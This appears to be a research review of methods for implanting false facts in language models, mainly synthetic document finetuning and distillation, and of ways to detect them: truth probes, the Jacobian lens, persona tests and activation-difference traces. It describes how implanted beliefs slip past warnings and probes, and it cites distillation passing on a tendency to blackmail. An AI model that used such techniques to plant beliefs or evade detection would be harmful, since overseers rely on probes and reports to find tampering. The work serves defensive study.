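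Distillation on questions and answers keeps the student in the chat format, which should make this kind of damage less likely but doesn't rule it out. In the invented-world experiment, after on-policy self-distillation, Qwen3-1.7B's responses to 4.3% of general knowledge questions contained no readable answer.

### The fact in unrelated answers

Finetuning can also make the new material appear in answers to unrelated questions. This was most extreme when Qwen3-1.7B was finetuned on a larger version of the invented world, with seven kinds of things and 25 of each. The model then got nearly every general knowledge question wrong, and about half of those wrong answers contained an invented name. After finetuning on the smaller world, about 4% of responses contained one, including an answer of "Ormavel Valley" to an arithmetic question. After MixSD on the larger world, at most 3.4% of the errors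 contained an invented name.

A small model trained on short answers for 20 passes is prone to this problem. In SDF, the leak is usually milder, as with the model that brought up an ALS drug in career advice, and the masked tag and web text that Slocum and colleagues use reduce it further. These measures may still have a drawback. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* reports that training on fewer documents or mixing in unrelated text makes a model's internal activations less biased towards the implanted subject, but that both changes also affect how strongly the model believes the fact.

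Distillation from questions largely avoids stray mentions, but DiSC may not. Its loss includes the opening words of each sentence, where the teacher already assigns high probability to names from the article, as in the Padma Bridge example. The DiSC study measured general abilities but not stray mentions.

The student may also inherit other traits from its teacher. *GhostBusters*, by Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, cites experiments in which distillation passed on negative emotion, political censorship and a tendency to blackmail. Some of these traits carried over even after the researchers removed the training examples that plainly showed them. This is less of a concern when the teacher is the student with a description in its prompt, because the two start with the same weights. With a different model as the teacher, the student could pick up traits unrelated to the fact. SDF might carry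 a similar risk, because the model that writes the documents is usually not the one trained on them.

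## Does the model represent the learned fact as synthetic?

A model that answers "450°F" may still have stored the claim differently from facts it learned in pretraining. It might detect during training that a machine wrote the cake documents. It might represent the claim as false but still repeat it, or represent it as part of a story or as a belief of the assistant character it plays. Training might also shift the model's internal activations so that comparing them with the original model's reveals the subject of the documents.

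Any of these can be true without the others. For example, Llama can recognise a document as machine-written and still adopt its claim. Researchers have looked for each in document-finetuned models, and for some in prompted models, which could serve as teachers in distillation. No published study seems to have looked in a student distilled from a prompted teacher. Sutradhar and Roger distilled a student from SDF models, but they report only how often the student followed the facts.

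### Noticing that a machine wrote the documents

Slocum and colleagues showed the original Llama 3.3 70B a sample of 40 training documents and asked how machine-written they looked. For most of the facts, Llama rated the documents as highly synthetic, often nearly as synthetic as documents that opened with an explicit warning. Training the same model on these documents still implanted the facts. Either the model doesn't assess realism during training, or that assessment has little effect on what it learns.

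Each finetuned model rated the documents about its own fact as more realistic than the original Llama did. For two of the more plausible facts, the Kansas vote and the drug approval, the finetuned models rated the documents as more realistic than ordinary web pages. A model's rating apparently depends partly on whether it accepts what a document claims, so asking a finetuned model whether its training data was genuine is a poor check.

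The researchers then put a notice at the top of every document, stating that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version also summarised the description and pointed out which parts were untrue. Another version called the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan". These notices weakened belief in egregious facts but had little or no effect on the more plausible ones. When asked directly whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily spotted the notice and recognised the documents as false.

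The training loss may explain why a warning does so little. If a document opens with a warning and then recommends 450°F throughout, the model still predicts it better by giving "450" a high probability, and the loss doesn't reward doubting the claim. A model could in principle learn to expect "450" only after a warning, which would leave its ordinary answers unchanged, but for plausible facts this mostly doesn't happen. Similarly, in the usual SDF recipe the model reads a masked tag before every document, yet it still gives the false answer when the tag is absent.

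This is harder to reconcile with earlier work by Krasheninnikov and others, which Slocum and colleagues cite as evidence that models favour trustworthy-looking sources when their training data conflicts. One possible explanation is that the synthetic documents all agree with each other. A model learns to weigh sources if doing so helps it predict later text, and this training set has no reliable source recommending 350°F, so weighing sources would not help. That is only a guess, since the two lines of work differ in many other ways.

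An instruction to pretend prevented belief when the model trained on conversations, but it had a smaller effect in documents. There, it prevented belief in the egregious facts and substantially reduced belief when the model compared the true and false descriptions, but it didn't prevent belief in every case. Slocum and colleagues suggest that models may be less critical of training text formatted like pretraining documents.

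This matters for distillation because the student normally trains on conversations. The text should resemble the student's own writing, since a copy of the same model wrote it, but the claims may be unfamiliar. A researcher could ask the original model to rate which of the teacher's answers seem to follow an instruction, then check whether training on those answers teaches the fact less well. One could also put a warning in the student's context during training, keep the usual description in the teacher's context, and remove the warning for the test. If the student then went back to 350°F, it would have learned to give the false answer only when the warning is present.

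### Looking for truth in the activations

An activation is a list of thousands of numbers that a model computes at each token in each of its layers. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads one of these lists and estimates whether a statement is true. If *h* is the activation, the probe computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where *w* is a list of weights that the researcher fits on statements known to be true or false. One way to get *w* is to subtract the average activation on false statements from the average on true ones. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, which averaged (1, 1) on true statements and (−1, 1) on false ones. Then *w* would be (2, 0). The probe would ignore the second number, which carries no information about truth, and give a typical true statement 0.88 and a typical false one 0.12.

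Slocum and colleagues fitted their probe on 200 statements about which categories real things belong to, such as whether an airline is a company. For each multiple-choice question about an implanted fact, they then tested the probe on one statement with the false answer and one with the true answer. The probe succeeded only if it classified the false statement as true and the true statement as false, so a probe that classified every statement as true would score zero.

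SDF models scored high in most categories, but not on the most egregious facts. For the other facts, the probe classified the implanted answer as true and the answer it replaced as false.

High scores call for caution because prompted models also scored high, even though they often abandon the fact when challenged. The probe reads the last token of an answer to a question, so it may partly detect whether the model would give that answer. Adding a system prompt that warned of false finetuning lowered the score more for prompted models than for SDF models, much as it had in the behavioural tests. The probe also seemed less reliable on statements written as ordinary chat answers, where it classified many false ones as true even in the unmodified model.

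*What happens when you train models on false facts* gives figures for three egregious claims in two smaller Llama models. The table shows a probe's truth score for each claim before and after SDF, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| False claim | 3B before | 3B after | 8B before | 8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to bake a cake | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| A new dwarf planet found in 2024 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
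| Arithmetic depends on location | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.94 |

In the 8B model, the cake claim scored near the middle of the probe's scale after training, neither clearly true nor clearly false. The claim about the dwarf planet scored as true before any training, although the planet doesn't exist. Comparing a model's scores before and after training is therefore safer than relying on a single high score.

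### A probe that tries to catch the implanted facts

A model could represent implanted falsehoods much like truths and still keep a feature that distinguishes them. To look for such a feature, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a single Llama 3.1 8B model. They also included 20 topics they hadn't trained it on. They fitted a probe to separate true from false statements on 59 of these 60 topics, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each topic.

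The implanted true facts are included so that the probe can't identify the false facts just by detecting signs of recent training on synthetic documents. It has to rely on something that the false facts share and the true ones lack, whether or not the model learned the true ones from generated text.

This probe detected most of the implanted falsehoods, but it missed all those about events after the training cutoff and three of the five about events before it. After-cutoff facts are weak evidence here, as elsewhere. The three missed facts from before the cutoff are stronger evidence, because they contradict something the model had presumably read.

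When the researchers left out the implanted true facts, the probe detected more of the before-cutoff facts but still missed all the after-cutoff ones. This suggests that SDF leaves a mark of synthetic origin as well as any mark of falsity, and that a probe that can use both still misses some facts. To save computation, this experiment mixed in no web text, so the usual recipe might leave a fainter mark.

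The probe's ability to tell the facts apart doesn't prove that the model disbelieves the synthetic ones. To see what the probe relied on, Slocum and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks an activation into many features that each respond to a recognisable kind of text. Some of the features that pushed the probe towards "false" respond to conspiracy theories and to errors like calling Toronto the capital of Canada. This fits the idea that the model represents the synthetic facts as false. But two features that pushed the probe towards "true" respond to things being statistically normal and to people making cautious or traditional choices, so the probe may be detecting the surprised tone of the synthetic documents. The activations of a model trained on documents with a flatter tone might not contain this signal.

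### Counting words for "false" in the middle layers

Sutradhar and Roger look for disbelief with the Jacobian lens, a tool from other researchers at Anthropic. In a model's last layer, a fixed calculation turns the activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The lens estimates which tokens an activation from an earlier layer points towards. With $h_\ell$ for the activation in layer ℓ, the scores are

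$$z = U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell\, h_\ell)$$

Here *U* and norm are the model's own last steps. The matrix $J_\ell$ converts an activation at layer ℓ into the last layer's terms by approximating how a small change in that activation would change the final one. The researchers estimated these matrices for Qwen3-8B from 24 short, general texts.

The measure counts how many of the ten highest-scoring tokens at each position are on a list of falsity words. The list has 15 English words, such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken", and 35 Chinese words, because Qwen's activations often decode to Chinese. If the model represents a statement as false while repeating it, such words should be among the top ten even if they never appear in its output.

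The table gives the average count across layers 16 to 28 of 36, just after each model has read a fact in its prompt.

| Model | Fact in the prompt | Falsity words in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| SDF on one fact | The fact it trained on | 0.006 |
| SDF on one fact | A false fact from another SDF model | 0.324 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | False | 0.013 |
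| Prompt-conditioned SDF | True | 0.010 |

The original model produced about one falsity word for every two readings when the fact was false, and almost none when it was true. An SDF model showed almost no sign of treating its implanted fact as false, but it still treated other false claims that way. The prompt-conditioned model, which was trained to accept whatever fact its prompt contained, hardly distinguished new false facts from true ones.

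Readings taken while the models answered questions showed a similar pattern. A model that rejects a fact would write about rejecting it, and that text alone would raise the count. So for those models, the researchers used answers written by the prompt-conditioned model, which treat the fact as true.

Fitting a new lens to each trained model tested whether finetuning had simply moved the model's representation of falsity to where the original lens couldn't find it. The new lenses made no real difference, and the gap between false and true facts in the prompt stayed at or below 0.004 for every trained model.

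A more serious problem is that the prompt-conditioned training lowered the count for falsehoods in general. When the researchers put simple false statements in the system prompt without the tags that mark a fact to accept, the original model's count was 1.74, while the trained models' counts were between 0.31 and 0.34. Inside the tags, the trained models' counts fell almost to zero. So the count is low partly because the trained models are less likely to flag false statements in their prompt in general, which isn't quite the same as believing a particular one.

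The lens also predicted behaviour unevenly. If a low count shows belief, the model should defend facts with low counts more often. For the prompt-conditioned model, the correlation between a fact's count and how often the model stood by it after two objections was +0.03, essentially no relationship. After reinforcement learning it was −0.37, a moderate correlation in the expected direction. The English list also contains no word for fiction, hypothesis or pretence, so a model could represent a claim as part of a game and still score near zero.

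For distillation, the first row of the table may be the most useful. It covers the original model with a false fact in its prompt, which is close to the simplest kind of teacher and had the strongest signs of rejecting the fact. The prompted Llama that passed the truth probe had a far more persuasive prompt, which may explain why the two results differ. A researcher choosing between teacher prompts could measure the teacher's falsity count under each one, as well as how it answers.

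A student might not inherit this internal rejection, because the distillation loss compares only the two models' output probabilities. The student will learn to hedge if the rejection makes the teacher hedge, but the loss doesn't train it to copy a rejection that has no effect on the teacher's output. But the student has already learned that cakes bake at 350°F, and distillation might teach it to say "450" without changing how it represents the claim. One could test this by training an SDF model and a distilled student until they give the false answer equally often, then comparing their falsity counts while they write about cakes. A much higher count in the student would suggest that distillation had changed its answers more than its representation of the claim.

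### Real or fictional?

One feature that counted against truth in the adversarial probe responds to impossible hypothetical questions, such as how long a snail would take to crawl around the moon. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the model may represent implanted facts somewhat like hypothetical scenarios. However, this was one of the 20 features they examined, and it was far from the strongest.

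Sutradhar and Roger tested instead whether training blurs the line between real and imaginary things, using a method from Nutter and others. They asked whether a named thing is real or fictional and began the model's reply with "It is". For each thing *e*, they then compared the probabilities of the two possible next words:

$$p(e) = \frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{real}) + P(\text{fictional})}$$

Each *p(e)* is an average over three wordings of the question and three system prompts. The separation score is the average *p(e)* for 24 real things minus the average for 24 fictional things of the same types. A model that always answers correctly with full confidence scores 1. One set of fictional things, such as Hogwarts, came from well-known stories and was paired with real counterparts such as Eton College. The other set was newly invented and included a mineral called orrenite.

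| Fictional things | Model | *p(e)* for real things | *p(e)* for fictional things | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From known stories | Original | 0.994 | 0.002 | 0.992 |
| From known stories | SDF on one fact | 0.988 | 0.063 | 0.925 |
| From known stories | Prompt-conditioned SDF | 0.994 | 0.009 | 0.985 |
| Newly invented | Original | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
| Newly invented | SDF on one fact | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |
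| Newly invented | Prompt-conditioned SDF | 0.958 | 0.116 | 0.842 |

The SDF row averages 25 models, each trained on a different fact. They still recognised real things and mostly recognised Hogwarts as fictional, but the average probability they gave to a newly invented thing being real rose from under 1% to 34%. The models' scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed, so an ordinary check for forgetting would have missed this rise.

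None of the things in the test appear in the implanted facts, so the result doesn't directly show how the model classifies those facts. But it fits poorly with the idea that SDF teaches a model to treat confident documents about unfamiliar things as fiction. A model that learned this would presumably become more doubtful about orrenite. Instead, the model seems to learn that an unfamiliar name probably refers to something real. A more direct test would ask the same question about the implanted fact's own inventions, such as Dr. Elena Marconi.

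The prompt-conditioned model did better, possibly because its training included many ordinary conversations with the original model's answers. The difference between 0.938 and 0.842 could also be partly chance, because there were only 24 pairs and the 95% intervals for those two scores overlap. The interval for SDF, however, lies entirely below the original model's.

### A weaker line between true and false

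The LessWrong experiments on the smaller Llama models found a related side effect. They also tested 40 simple statements unrelated to the implanted claims, such as that Shakespeare wrote *The Hunger Games*. The table gives the probe's average readings for the 8B model after different kinds of training, and the gap between them.

| Training data | True statements | False statements | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
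| None | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| False claim about cakes | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.78 |
| False claim about a dwarf planet | 0.76 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| False claim about arithmetic | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.67 |
| Travel-booking dialogues | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.88 |
| Conversations with an assistant | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.89 |
| Maths problems | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.75 |

All three false claims narrowed the gap. Two of the control datasets left it unchanged, but the third, a set of maths problems, narrowed it by 0.13, about as much as the false claims did on average. *What happens when you train models on false facts* attributes this to the change of subject matter, so falsehood can't be the only cause of the narrowing. The number of documents may also matter, because the three false claims had 40,000, 60,000 and 80,000 documents, and those with more documents narrowed the gap more, though the claims themselves also differed.

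The gap between probe readings for true and false statements can narrow by the same amount for different reasons. In the 8B model, readings for true statements fell, while those for false ones barely changed. In the 3B model, readings for true statements barely changed, while the average for false ones rose from 0.08 to between 0.14 and 0.18. Fitting a new probe after training didn't restore the gap in either model, so the old probe's direction wasn't simply out of date. Still, 40 statements are a small sample, and larger models may represent truth more robustly.

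Distillation might do less of this damage, because its loss mostly preserves the student's unrelated predictions. But a teacher whose prompt describes an invented scientist will treat her as real, and a student trained on enough such answers could become more willing to accept other invented names. Asking both the student and its prompted teacher the question about real and fictional things would help identify the cause. If the teacher also accepted orrenite as real, the student could have copied the habit, but if only the student did, the cause would be the training itself.

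### A fact that only the assistant believes

A model might also store a claim as something a particular character believes. The post *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* tests this by training the model on synthetic documents which state that a claim is false but that Qwen3 believes it. One such claim is an obscure biochemical error about lipoic acid. The post then checks whether the model repeats the claim when it acts as Qwen3.

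The recipe resembles the one in earlier SDF work and uses about 20,000 documents of roughly 1,000 tokens each, with two web pages for every document. The researchers then asked the model 16 questions, half about what Qwen3 believes and half about the claim itself. They repeated the questions with system prompts that told the model that it was Qwen3, that it was Claude, that it should role-play as Qwen3, or nothing at all.

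After training, the model said under every prompt that Qwen3 believes the lipoic acid claim. It asserted the claim itself more often when its prompt said it was Qwen3, and most often when told to role-play as Qwen3. Results were similar for several other harmless claims, though one about haemoglobin had little effect. The model repeated the popular myth that the Great Wall of China is visible from space as often under the Claude prompt as under the Qwen3 prompts.

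The model adopted false claims that could hurt someone much less readily than harmless ones. An example is the claim that nickel carbonyl, a toxic compound, forms only at high industrial temperatures. Reasoning before answering also slowed adoption. With reasoning, the model took more than 3,000 training steps to assert the false claim at the level it reached within 500 steps without reasoning.

The researchers consider the result largely negative, since they had thought the model might adopt the errors much more strongly. Still, the results show that a model can assert a claim in one role even though it has learned that the claim is false. A model's statement of a fact is therefore weak evidence about how it has stored that fact, unless its answer stays the same when its role changes.

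Ordinary SDF is less prone to this problem. Its documents are about cakes or gravity and normally don't mention what any AI system believes. A distilled student, however, trains almost entirely on an assistant's answers. It could learn that cakes bake at 450°F, or only that this assistant says so. Either would let it predict the training text equally well.

To find out which the student had learned, a researcher could ask it the same questions under another assistant's name and have it continue a recipe blog outside the chat format. If it answered 350°F in those settings, that would suggest it had tied the claim to its role as an assistant. SDF models have already shown transfer in the opposite direction, since they learn the claim from documents and then give the false answer as assistants.

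The post proposes a distillation experiment for a different reason. A model told in its prompt that it is Qwen3 may repeat the error because it takes the prompt as an instruction to behave as Qwen3 would. The researchers suggest using context distillation to train the persona into the model, then removing the prompt. If the model still repeated the error, the instruction couldn't be the explanation. They list this as a next step and haven't reported doing it.

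After SDF on one new fact, the model also became more confident about other facts it hadn't learned, without becoming more accurate. Like the readiness to accept invented minerals, this suggests that SDF can make a model too willing to treat unfamiliar things as known. An automated grader rated both confidence and accuracy, so the finding is preliminary.

### What an outsider can find

The simplest way to look for an implanted fact is to ask the model. Slocum and colleagues told finetuned models that their recent training had included false information and asked what it might be. Some models trained with plain SDF named the right subject. One said it was hard to pinpoint anything false, but gave the ALS drug Relyvrio as an example of an area where errors might occur.

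A second version of the question suggests that the models were not identifying the implanted fact as false. When the researchers said that the recent training had included *true* information, the models mentioned the implanted subject about as often, so the subject evidently came up easily whether the question was about true or false information. Adding web pages and the masked tag to the training almost eliminated these mentions. Even then, a second model that hadn't been told the subject could often help the first one identify it within four turns of conversation.

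Someone with access to both the original and the finetuned model can skip the conversation. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* describes how. The researchers run both models on 10,000 samples of ordinary text and record their middle-layer activations at the first five tokens. At each position *j*, they average the difference between the finetuned and original activations:

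$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{finetuned}}_{j}(x_i) - h^{\text{original}}_{j}(x_i)\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is the *i*-th sample and *N* is 10,000. Although the samples are unrelated to the implanted fact, the average difference is still meaningful because finetuning has pushed the activations in the same direction on every text.

The researchers interpret this average in two ways. They insert it into a prompt designed to make the model name whatever the activation represents. For Gemma 3 1B trained on the cake claim, the most likely word was "Culinary", with a probability of about 52%. They also add a multiple of the average to the finetuned model's activations while it writes, which exaggerates the effect of the training. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the Gemma model with this addition wrote a heading about a cake-baking method.

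An automated investigator based on GPT-5 tried to work out what each of 33 finetuned models had been trained on. Twenty of them were SDF models, one for each pairing of five false facts with four original models. When given the activation results, the investigator was more than twice as good at identifying the general subject as investigators that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying details.

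It is easier to tell from these traces what the training data was about than whether it was false. The investigator concluded that the cake model had been finetuned on technical baking instructions. That answer scored 3 out of 5, and in the published part of it the investigator doesn't say that the instructions were wrong. A readable trace also doesn't show that the model itself uses the information. An outsider can read the trace only by comparing the finetuned model with the original, and the finetuned model doesn't have the original to compare itself with.

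The paper attributes the trace to overfitting on the subject that all the training documents share. Removing the constant push from the activations made the models worse at predicting their finetuning data and better at predicting unrelated text.

Mixing in unrelated text removed most of the trace, but in some cases the model also learned the intended material less well. In a small test with Qwen3-1.7B and 8,000 documents, Slocum and colleagues weakened the trace this way without reducing belief, but doing so required substantial extra computation. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* warns that other signs of narrow finetuning may remain even when mixing removes this one.

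A student trained on conversations about a single fact would probably carry such a trace too, because the questions are all about the same subject. The trace might be weaker than after SDF, since the distillation loss is computed on fewer tokens. The closest existing evidence comes from one of the 33 models, a Qwen2.5 7B from research on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a preference from data that doesn't mention it. In the usual version of that experiment, a model whose prompt says it loves cats writes lists of numbers, and a copy without the prompt trains on them.

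This is a simple form of prompted-teacher distillation, although it uses hard targets and teaches a preference instead of a fact. The activation difference in the trained Qwen still pointed to "cat" and "kitty", and in the published example the automated investigator scored 5 out of 5 for identifying the effect of the training. A prompted teacher can therefore leave a readable trace in its student even when the training text never names the subject. To compare the methods properly, a researcher would measure the trace in an SDF model and a distilled student that have learned the same false fact equally firmly, with each method tested with and without unrelated data mixed into the training.
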